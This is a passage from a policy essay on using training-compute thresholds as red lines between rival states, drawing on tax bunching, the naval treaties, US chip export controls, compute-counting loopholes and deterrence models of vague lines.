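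Casper and colleagues accept that compute and cost can be poor proxies, but argue they may be the only workable ones until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. Rival governments are even further from having an evaluator that both would trust. This is a good argument for using compute to decide which projects to inspect, but a weak one for using it to decide which data centers to attack, because the lack of a better measure does not make false alarms less harmful.

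### How a fixed number ages

The largest training runs soon exceed a threshold set near their current size. The first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030.

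Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used a different method and got broadly similar results. Their median forecast was 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, it was 165 by the end of 2028. Both sets of figures probably understate how many models a law would cover, since they include only notable ones. Epoch AI also counts all versions developed from one original training run as a single model, while a regulator might count each separately.

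Most of this growth comes from larger budgets and better chips. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be only a tenth the size of the largest run about 18 months later.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose they reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If building a model capable of a certain kind of cyberattack takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, it will take 5 × 10²⁵ next year and about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the year after. A limit of 10²⁶ would catch the first model and miss the other two, though all three could do the same damage.

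Recent measurements suggest that AI abilities are growing faster than they used to. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Its original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. These figures do not show how much less compute a given ability needs, because the newer models also used more compute. But a compute threshold is meant to track ability, and the relation between the two is shifting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning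 models. Those models depend heavily on reinforcement learning and test-time compute, neither of which a limit on pre-training covers.

A fixed threshold can therefore come to catch more harmless projects while missing more dangerous ones. Threshold B in the earlier example catches six dangerous projects and five harmless ones. After a few years, it might catch four dangerous projects and 30 harmless ones. Raising it would reduce the false alarms but miss more dangerous projects, and lowering it would do the reverse. Once compute becomes a worse guide to danger, no new value will restore the old results, and the governments need to measure something else. This is why Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the value.

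An old threshold can still catch dangerous models after models above it have become ordinary. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous even if 200 other models can do the same, and better methods may make a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2030 more dangerous than one of 2025. Other dangers depend on what the rival has. A model that finds flaws in military software, for example, gives its owner an advantage mainly while the rival has nothing comparable. Governments worried about the first kind of danger have reason to keep an old threshold or even lower it, despite the growing number of models to inspect. Those worried about the second kind can raise the threshold as the largest models grow.

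### Keeping a threshold up to date

Scheduled revision is the most familiar remedy. The EU's AI Office can move its threshold in either direction, as Kumar and Manning note, but two rival governments would have to agree on each change. They would also have to choose how often to meet, and the METR estimates show how easily they could get this wrong. If reviews were two years apart, time horizons would grow about 11-fold between them at a doubling every seven months, and about 100-fold at the newer pace.

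The governments could avoid repeated bargaining by agreeing on a formula, such as multiplying the limit by 4.6 each year to match the expected growth of the largest runs. That would keep the number of covered models down, but it would also let more capable models escape coverage. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model just under the new limit would be as capable as one trained by the old methods with almost 14 times the compute allowed by the previous year's limit.

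Another option is to set the threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period and covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest model had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for the next three months would be 5 × 10²⁵. They estimate that this definition would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with an uncertainty range of about six to 35. An inspectorate could plan for that caseload much more easily than for one that keeps growing.

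This works less well between rivals. Each government would need to know the size of the other's largest model, which may be secret, and whoever trains the largest model moves the threshold for everyone. That does little harm if crossing the threshold leads to an inspection, since the largest model is always covered. But a moving threshold cannot cap model size. If two governments agreed never to exceed twice the size of the largest existing model, each could double the limit by training right up to it. Ten rounds of this would raise the limit about a thousandfold without anyone breaking the agreement.

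Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best. This definition focuses on what systems can do and avoids the problems of measuring compute. They acknowledge that a slowdown or a sudden advance could sharply change how many systems it covers. The definition also requires tests that both sides accept, and the title of METR's November 2026 report describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

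Expiry dates change what happens when negotiations fail. With scheduled revision, the old number usually stays in force until both governments agree on a new one. With an expiry date, the limit ends on that day unless they renew it. Expiry prevents an obsolete number from triggering a crisis years later, but it favors whichever government would prefer no limit, because that government can wait for the limit to lapse. The choice again depends on how much harm each of the two errors would do. If crossing the line brings an inspection, an outdated limit mostly wastes inspectors' time, and the governments should keep it until they have a better one. If crossing it brings an attack, false alarms are so dangerous that letting an outdated limit lapse may be safer.

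### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, set limits for itself before it knew what its future models would be like. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied safety measures to levels of capability and left the highest levels to be defined later. The company committed to pause training more powerful models if its models became more capable before the necessary measures were ready. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

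Critics saw this as the company abandoning a promise that had become inconvenient. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement whose organizers cited the change. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

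In the earlier example's terms, Anthropic had come to think that the consequence it had chosen, a pause, was too burdensome. Pausing is expensive for a company and prevents less harm if competitors build similar models anyway. Those are good reasons to choose a higher threshold or a milder consequence. But Anthropic itself would have had to pause, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or escaping a burden it had knowingly accepted. A state that rewrites its own red line will face the same suspicion, particularly if it does so just as the line begins to restrain it.

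## Guarding a bright line against evasion

When a limit is a number, a rival knows how much it can do without crossing it. If an agreement threatens retaliation against any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a government that wants the largest model it can train without provoking retaliation will plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Economists have measured this kind of behavior among taxpayers, whose choices are recorded in millions of tax returns.

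### Taxpayers just below the line

In most income taxes, someone who moves into a higher bracket pays the higher rate only on the income above the bracket's threshold. Economists call that threshold a kink. At a notch, one more dollar of income makes the total tax bill jump. *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) reviews the research on how people cluster, or bunch, at both kinds of threshold.

Kinks have a modest effect. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) studied American tax returns and found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where tax first falls due, and none at any other kink. A simple model of tax evasion could explain the pattern at the credit's first kink, so some of the self-employed people who bunched there may have changed the income they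 reported rather than the income they earned.

Pakistan's income tax had notches, or jumps in the tax owed, because each bracket's rate applied to a person's entire income. A self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed another 12,500 rupees in tax, so someone who earned 510,000 took home less than someone who earned 500,000. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) uses these jumps to estimate how strongly taxpayers respond. A chapter of *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (Waseem, 2013), based on their joint work, gives the method and results.

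The data covered about four million returns from 2006 to 2009. The two economists sorted incomes into 500-rupee bins and counted the people in each. To estimate what the counts would have been without a notch, they fitted a smooth curve to the bins outside the affected range and extended it across that range. They set the upper end of the range so that the number of people missing above the notch matched the surplus below it. Self-employed people also tend to report round numbers, and the notches were at round numbers, so the main estimates leave out everyone who reported a multiple of 1,000 rupees.

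At the four notches that Kleven and Waseem (2012) examined most closely in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, the surplus just below the line was between 1.7 and 5.5 times the number of people the curve predicted for a single bin. A 2008 reform suggests that the notches caused this surplus. When Pakistan replaced the notches for wage earners with kinks, they found that the bunching disappeared from the old notches and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

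Many people nevertheless failed to respond. A self-employed person earning just above a notch could have worked less and taken home more, yet Waseem estimates that between 51 and 86 percent of those who would have been in that range without the notch stayed there. Some of them had misunderstood the tax rates, a mistake that became less common as people gained experience of filing.

A government with an AI program has lawyers and engineers to study the limit, so it is unlikely to cross it by mistake. It also faces a far steeper notch than any taxpayer does if a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP triggers an attack and a slightly smaller one has no consequence. Consequences that increase in steps, such as more frequent inspections for larger runs, would be more like a kink and would give the government less reason to stay just under the limit.

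A steep notch can also make people too cautious. Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, imagines a motorist who pays a huge penalty for driving at 56 miles per hour and nothing at 55. If he doesn't trust his speedometer, he may drive at 45. How close people come to a line therefore depends partly on how accurately they can measure their own conduct. Developers can estimate training compute quite well, so a compute limit may produce less of this caution.

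### A simple rule with a general clause behind it

In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, argued that how often a situation arises depends on the rule, which complicates the usual advice to write rules only for common situations. Once a rule treats an unusual transaction favorably, taxpayers start using that transaction. In Levmore's summary, the danger is that "the uncommon will become common", and a rule that missed a few cases ends up missing many.

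Suppose 100,000 people sell a business each year, and 100 of them happen to use an unusual contract that escapes tax. Each of these contracts costs the treasury $10,000, or $1 million in all. A clause to close the gap would cost every seller $30 in extra advice, or $3 million in all, so it isn't worth writing. Then tax advisers notice the gap, 20,000 sellers adopt the contract, and the annual loss rises to $200 million. The legislature now has to write the clause, the advisers look for another gap, and after decades of this the tax code is enormous.

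Weisbach proposes an anti-avoidance standard, a general clause that lets the authorities disregard arrangements made to defeat the purpose of a rule. Unusual contracts that exploit a gap in the rule then stay rare, because sellers expect to lose the tax benefit if they adopt them for tax reasons. On this view, the vague clause makes precise rules workable, since the legislature can leave such gaps open and keep the rules short instead of trying to cover every case.

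The objection is that the clause brings back the uncertainty that rules are supposed to remove. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* explains that the law doesn't generally require people to pay as much tax as possible, and that someone with two ways of arranging his money may choose the cheaper. At some point governments decide that this has gone too far, but people dispute where that point is, and some deny any meaningful difference between acceptable and unacceptable savings. *Designing a General Anti-Abuse Rule* defends general clauses on the ground that specific legislation will never catch every abuse, but argues that they should be limited to egregious cases and surrounded by safeguards.

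This seems a fair answer where courts apply the clause, because the uncertainty falls mainly on people trying to get as close to the line as they can, and everyone else can rely on the rule. Lawmakers can also add a safe harbor, a zone where conduct is certainly lawful. Levmore compares this to an airline that guarantees a seat to anyone who checks in fifteen minutes before departure and often seats people who come later.

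The airline alone decides what happens to latecomers. The tax authority has a similar privilege, because it can look behind the form of a transaction while the taxpayer usually cannot. Two rival governments would each claim that privilege, Washington over Chinese projects and Beijing over American ones.

Levmore also suggests hiding part of the rule. A government might announce a lower tax on assets held for some minimum period between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ends. Taxpayers couldn't aim just past the line, and anyone who wanted to be safe could hold for five years. A state could do the same with a compute limit, and could use cryptography to prove later that it hadn't changed the number. But a tax authority can send a bill to someone who guessed wrong, whereas a state whose rival accidentally crosses a hidden red line has to retaliate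 or back down.

### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy capped their total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. They limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not cap how many each navy could build. Britain wanted to keep its new Hawkins-class cruisers, which came close to 10,000 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns, and the limit allowed it to.

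Many wartime cruisers had been half that size or less, with 6-inch guns. After 1922 all five navies ordered ships near the maximum, because none wanted its cruisers to meet bigger ones. The American designers of the Pensacola class saved weight so carefully that the ships came out about 900 tons under the limit, much like Levmore's motorist at 45 miles per hour. Other ships exceeded it. Japan's Myōkō class displaced about 11,000 tons, and Italy's Zara class somewhat more, because the Italian navy wanted thick armor and accepted that this would put the ships over the limit. By the usual account, Britain learned of the Italian excess in 1936, when the damaged cruiser *Gorizia* came into Gibraltar for repairs.

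The treaty powers took eight years to add the missing cap on numbers. A conference at Geneva failed in 1927, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the United States, Britain and Japan to 18, 15 and 12 cruisers with 8-inch guns. Cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches fell into a separate category. Japan then built the Mogami-class cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in turrets that a shipyard could swap for 8-inch ones. It began swapping them in 1939, after it had left the treaty system.

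These ships raise three different problems. The Pensacola class was lawfully designed to stay below the line. Its builders kept to the limit in fact and on paper, and a rival that disliked the result could only ask for a different limit. The guns of the Mogami class were a circumvention. They complied with the treaty's wording, but the builders were preparing to defeat its purpose, which was to limit the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns. A more detailed rule might have counted ships by the largest gun their turret rings could take, and an anti-avoidance standard might have covered the case even if no one had foreseen it. The Zara class was a secret breach. Different wording would not have helped, since Italy was already violating the treaty, and the other powers needed inspectors and a way to respond.

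Confusing these problems leads to bad policy. If a state retaliates against lawful design, its rival loses the main reason to stay below the line. If a state answers cheating by lowering the limit, it burdens only those who comply. One project can also raise two problems at once. The Mogami ships were much heavier than the 8,500 tons Japan declared, so they circumvented one clause and breached another.

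### Chips designed to fit

American controls on selling AI chips to China have gone through the same process faster. The US government imposes these rules on companies, so the Commerce Department can change them without negotiating with Beijing.

In its rule of October 7, 2022, the department required a license for a chip that reached two thresholds. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which was exactly the A100's speed. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the department had reason to care about both arithmetic and data exchange.

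A chip below either threshold needed no license. The department had warned Nvidia by letter in August, and by early November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic performance but had a link of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the link cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 scored about 15,800 for arithmetic, more than three times the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

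On October 17, 2023, the department stopped using link speed as a criterion and controlled any chip that scored 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, it added a density measure, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It also created a lower tier of controls, and a chip escaped the new rule entirely if it scored below 2,400 with a density below 3.2. By November the press was reporting Nvidia's plans for the H20, a chip with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

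Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tried to discourage this with something like an anti-avoidance standard. In December 2023 she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her department didn't control the H20 while she was in office. The chip had fast memory, which helps a finished model answer questions, but the rule didn't measure memory speed. In April 2025, under a new administration, the government told Nvidia that the H20 and chips with similar memory or link speeds needed a license. That summer it agreed to grant licenses, and in January 2026 it began to consider applications for chips scoring up to 21,000.

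All these rules dealt with where the chips went. A Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a data center abroad. The department asked for public comment on this kind of access in October 2023. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

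| What the rules left open | From | Until | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chips with slower links (A800, H800) | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| Weaker chips with fast memory (H20) | October 2023 | April 2025 | 18 months |
| Chips rented in foreign data centers | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months |

Nvidia responded to each of the first two rules within weeks, but the government took a year or more to respond to Nvidia, even though it could act alone. Two rivals would probably take longer to amend a treaty, as the eight years between the Washington and London treaties suggest.

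The A800 and H800 were openly advertised products that met the published limits. Whether they were lawful design or circumvention depends on what the limits were for. If the Commerce Department wanted to deny China the means to train advanced models, the H800 defeated that purpose because it kept all of the H100's arithmetic performance. If the department wanted only to keep China some distance behind, the H800's slower links between chips may have helped a little. Smuggling is simpler to classify. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. No choice of threshold would have prevented it, because the chips were already well above the limit.

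### What a count of training compute leaves out

Limits on training compute have similar gaps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The paper finds four activities that can make a model more capable without clearly counting towards the threshold.

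Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on selected data, is the easiest to deal with. The executive order didn't mention it. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble counts fine-tuning toward that total. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only when the original model was already above the threshold, so a developer could have avoided the count by starting with a model just below it.

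Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical. Fine-tuning typically uses less than one percent of the compute used in the original training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only when its total compute exceeds 15 percent of the original. The figure comes from research on how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. A 2 percent fall is about the smallest that can be distinguished from chance, and by their formula, achieving it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 percent more.

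Counting fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds a set fraction of the original training compute creates a second threshold that developers can stay below. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a limit of 10²⁶. Fine-tuning it with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16.7 percent of the original, counts and brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit. Fine-tuning it with 1.3 × 10²⁵, or 14.4 percent, doesn't count, although the true total of 1.03 × 10²⁶ is also over the limit. That gap is small, and adding up successive rounds of fine-tuning, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose, keeps it small. A more serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that some methods greatly improve a model with one percent of the original compute or less. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a different fraction. A company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's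 duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

Reusing a model means training a new one with the help of an old one, as in distillation. Neither the AI Act nor the executive order addressed it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can save up to about 90 percent of the compute, and propose two fixes. A law could cover every model trained with the help of a "teacher" model above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for such models, to 10²⁵ in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. The first seems better, because the savings vary so much. In their examples, one distilled model was 40 percent smaller than its teacher, while another took a fiftieth of the compute.

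Developers can also expand a trained model by adding untrained parts. The expanded model learns faster than a new one of the same size, which saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. A limit on "cumulative" compute probably covers both stages of training, but it doesn't cover an expanded model that performs as well as a larger one while its total compute stays below the limit. The proposed fix is again to lower the threshold, from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ or even 2 × 10²⁵.

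The largest gap is the computation a finished model uses to answer a request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can make up for about 100 times less training. They would convert the excess into training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that normally uses 10¹¹ operations at a time would count as a 10²⁶ model if its developer ran it at 10¹⁴. They add that running a model this way may be too expensive to be attractive, since every request costs more. That should reassure a regulator of commercial chatbots more than it reassures rival states, because an intelligence agency that needs a few hundred very good answers can afford to pay a thousand times the normal price for each.

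In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the AI Act, the executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice impose no duties on the use of compute to run a model. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models while they run. Fifteen are already supported by some commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. A treaty could define "compute" to include running a model, but the parties would struggle to verify compliance.

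These repairs also make the rule less like a bright line. An inspector can add up the operations in one training run. To apply all the repairs, the inspector would also have to know where a model came from, how its developer changed it afterwards and how much computation it uses on each request. The inspector would then have to apply conversion rates that, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Two governments could argue over each of these as easily as over the meaning of "dangerous". It may be better to leave some gaps in the text and rely on a general clause, as Weisbach advises for taxes, if the governments can find someone to apply it.

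### When stopping short is what the line was for

A bright line can work even when it causes bunching. If every driver does exactly 55 miles per hour, a 55 limit is working, because speed itself causes the danger and the legislature accepted that speed. Bunching is a problem when people can reduce the measured quantity without reducing the harm. One way to judge a line is to compare the conduct just below it with what would have happened without the line.

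By this test, the second chip rule, from 2023, restricted training much more than the first, from 2022, although Nvidia designed a chip to fit just inside each limit. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought the H100. Under the 2022 rule they bought the H800, which has all of the H100's arithmetic performance but a little under half of its link speed. Under the 2023 rule they bought the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance. The 2023 rule restricted the running of finished models much less than it restricted training.

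The cruiser limit kept cruisers from growing into small battleships, which would have undermined the caps on battleships. But it also set a size that every navy felt obliged to match, so ships became larger and more expensive than many of their predecessors. Minimum requirements can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer who builds a general AI system and a specialist who adapts it. In the model, when a low safety requirement applies only to the specialist, the developer can do less safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference, and the final product may be less safe than it would be with no requirement.

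A rival just below a limit may also cross it before anyone can respond. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. A training run that pauses at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is within a limit of 10²⁶, but it could pass the limit about two weeks after it resumes. If the other government needs 90 days to notice and respond, the run could grow by 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. A government that fears models above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to draw the line near 7 × 10²⁵. If its rival had three times as many chips, the line would have to be below 10²⁵, which would be a suitable trigger for inspections but not for attacks.

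## Predicting what a rival does when the line is vague

A rival cannot stop just under a limit if it doesn't know where the limit is. Suppose Washington warns Beijing only against AI that "threatens American security". A Chinese planner who wants to avoid retaliation has to guess how large a project Washington would tolerate, and may stay well below the guess. Vagueness can also frighten people. Perkovich, in *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that the less precisely people discuss nuclear weapons, the more fear others can arouse by hinting at their use.

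Critics of vague lines expect the planner to probe instead. China takes a small step, sees that nothing happens and takes another. No single step is clearly the one Washington meant to forbid, so Washington must either start a confrontation over something minor or let it pass. *Salami Tactics* (2021) raises this concern about American policy towards China and Russia, and argues that the United States should make the aggressor decide whether to escalate.

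### "No gas" and "some gas"

The classic argument for simple limits comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. The armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other in Europe, and *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes their agreement as largely tacit. Schelling asks what other limit they could have reached without talking. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defense or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer to both sides. But "no gas" has only one version. With a partial limit, each army would have had to guess which version the other had in mind, and a wrong guess at the start might have ruined the chance of any limit.

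Schelling concludes that a limit reached with little or no communication has to differ from its alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Korean War, the two sides could recognize a coastline, a river and the difference between atomic and other weapons, but they would have had much more trouble recognizing a limit on the size of atomic weapons. When the United States helped the French in Indochina, it sent equipment but no ground troops. A government can show that it is sending no troops more easily than it can show that it will send only a few.

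Conspicuous limits last partly because both sides fear what would follow without them. A government may accept a limited defeat if it doubts that the two sides could find a new limit in time. But Schelling accepts that a conspicuous limit may favor one side, or inconvenience both for no good reason, and still be the only one available.

His argument supports conspicuous limits, which are not always the same as exact ones. A ban on AI in launching nuclear weapons is conspicuous in the way "no gas" is. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is exact, but it differs only in degree from a limit of 2 × 10²⁶. Two governments could hardly arrive at it by watching each other, so they would have to write it down.

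### Why uncertainty works both ways

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), the economists Calfee and Craswell modeled how people respond to a vague law. They published a version in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. In one example, a railroad's sparks may set fire to nearby fields. Running more trains or buying fewer spark arresters raises the risk, x, and saves the railroad money. A court will later decide how much risk was permissible. If the railroad took more than that, it pays for the harm, L(x). The railroad knows how likely each possible decision is, but not which one the court will make.

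Let F(x) be the probability that the court sets the limit below x, so that the railroad has to pay. Let x* be the level of risk that is best for society as a whole. Starting from x*, the railroad's expected gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where the prime marks mean "the rate at which this rises as x rises". The part before the minus sign is the additional harm that the railroad expects to get away with, since the court may find that it did nothing wrong. The part after it is the increased chance of having to pay the whole bill. If the result is positive, the railroad takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the railroad is more careful than it should be.

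The amount of uncertainty affects the two parts differently. Suppose the court's possible decisions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on x*. The chance of escaping liability at x* is then one half, however wide the curve is. But F′(x*) is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, which measures the curve's width. When the curve is narrow, a little more risk greatly increases the chance of paying, so the railroad keeps a margin. That chance barely changes when the curve is wide, and the railroad takes too much risk. In this model, a court's errors change behavior even when they are equally likely in both directions. Calfee and Craswell point out that earlier writers had expected this only of errors that leaned one way.

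### A rival that guesses

The same reasoning applies to a red line if retaliation replaces the court's award. In this invented example, a rival gains 1 for every unit it advances. If it passes the point where the other state retaliates, it keeps what it took but suffers a loss of 20. It believes this point is normally distributed around T.

If the rival knows T exactly, it stops there, because taking one more unit would gain it 1 and lose it 20. It would cross only if it could take more than 20 units past the line in a single move, called a dash.

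Now suppose its belief has a standard deviation of 2, so that it thinks the response point is probably within 2 units of T. Each further unit still brings 1, but it also adds to the chance of losing 20. The rival stops when the next unit would add one chance in 20. On a normal curve, this happens at a distance d short of T, where

d = s × √(2 ln(7.98 / s))

Here s is the standard deviation, and 7.98 is the loss of 20 multiplied by 0.399, the peak height of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. For s = 2, the logarithm is 1.384 and the square root is 1.66, so the rival stops 2 × 1.66, or about 3.3, units short.

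Even with this caution, the rival has a 4.8 percent chance of having gone too far, which is an expected loss of 0.96. It has also given up 3.33 units compared with stopping at a known line, so it is 4.29 worse off in total. It therefore has less to lose by dashing. A dash that is certain to bring retaliation is now worthwhile if it gains more than 20 − 4.29, or about 15.7, beyond T.

With a standard deviation of 6, the rival stops about 4.5 units short and has a 23 percent chance of suffering retaliation anyway. It is about 9 worse off than with a known line, and a dash pays if it gains more than about 10. (The figure would be 11 if retaliation were certain, but a rival this unsure sees about a 5 percent chance of getting away with it even 10 units past T.)

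When the spread of the rival's belief about where the line sits is above roughly 8, the formula has no solution. No single unit then adds as much as a 1-in-20 chance of crossing the line, so the rival has no reason to stop anywhere.

| Standard deviation | Stops short of T by | Chance of retaliation anyway | A dash pays if it gains more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 5% | 15.7 |
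| 4.8 | 4.8 | 16% | 11.9 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 23% | 10 |
| 8 | does not stop | – | – |

The margin is widest at a standard deviation of about 4.8 and shrinks if the line is any vaguer. The other two columns get worse as vagueness increases from zero. If everything beyond the line is worth 12 to the rival, an exact or slightly vague line deters a dash, but one with a standard deviation of 6 does not.

For training compute, let T be 10²⁶ FLOP and let each unit be a tenth of an order of magnitude, or about 26 percent more compute. A rival with a standard deviation of 2 stops at about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One with a standard deviation of 6 stops at about 3.5 × 10²⁵, but it would rather dash if it could train a model somewhat above 10²⁷. If the line were exact, it would dash only if it could reach 10²⁸. At the growth rate mentioned earlier, a tenfold jump takes about 18 months, so developers might make one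 without thinking of it as a dash.

The example assumes the rival cares only about average results. Calfee and Craswell show that a risk-averse actor leaves a wider margin, so a cautious government might stop further back than in the example.

### A stricter line in exchange for certainty

Uncertainty burdens whoever has to live with it. Baker and Raskolnikov note in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favorable rules if they are clear.

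Rival states could make the same trade. With a standard deviation of 2, the rival is 4.29 worse off than with an exact line at T, so it would prefer an exact line 4 units short of T to the vague one. The state drawing the line would prefer it too. The rival would stop 4 units short of T instead of 3.3 and would not cross by accident, and a dash would have to gain 16 instead of 15.7. With a standard deviation of 6, both would do better with an exact line 9 units short of T.

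But the rival has to believe that the other state will retaliate at the new line, even though that state would tolerate another 4 or 9 units. The rival also has to be unable to evade the line, and an exact number makes evasion easier. If either condition fails, the vague line may be better.

The margin also depends on retaliation being severe as soon as the rival crosses. Calfee and Craswell consider a law under which offenders pay only for the harm above the permitted level, so that a slight violation costs almost nothing. Under such a law, uncertainty always leads people to go too far. Multiplying the penalty corrects this. In the example, suppose the rival loses 2 for each unit beyond the response point instead of a flat 20. At T it has an even chance of having crossed, so it loses 1 on average from the next unit, exactly what it gains. It therefore stops at T however uncertain it is about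 the response point, and a dash never leaves it better off. A state could adjust tariffs or inspections this finely, but could hardly do so with an attack on a data center.

### Where states have taken land

Models of this kind assume that governments calculate. The political scientist Dan Altman has studied what governments did when they wanted territory. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence in the 21st Century?* (2018), he compares a state to a robber facing a man with a wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back. Grabbing it is a fait accompli, a limited gain that one side takes without permission in the hope that the other will let it go.

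Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest between a state looking for something to grab and an opponent drawing red lines to stop it. The grabber looks for weak places in those lines where it can advance without openly firing on anyone. Altman identifies four kinds of weakness, which Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, apply to states trying to build nuclear weapons:

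- An arbitrary line has nothing to set it apart from the points on either side, so a small violation looks unimportant. Limits on how far a state may enrich uranium often have this problem.
- An imprecise line leaves its meaning open. India had promised Canada to use a Canadian-supplied reactor only for peaceful purposes, and in 1974 it called the bomb it made with the reactor's plutonium a "peaceful" explosion.
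- An incomplete line leaves another route open. A state that may not extract plutonium from spent fuel can enrich uranium instead.
- An unverifiable line forbids something that the other side cannot reliably see, such as a small hidden enrichment plant.

Altman's theory covers red lines that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. Only imprecision makes a line vague in the way a legal standard is. A compute threshold can be precise and still have the other three flaws, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer numerical red lines to verbal ones.

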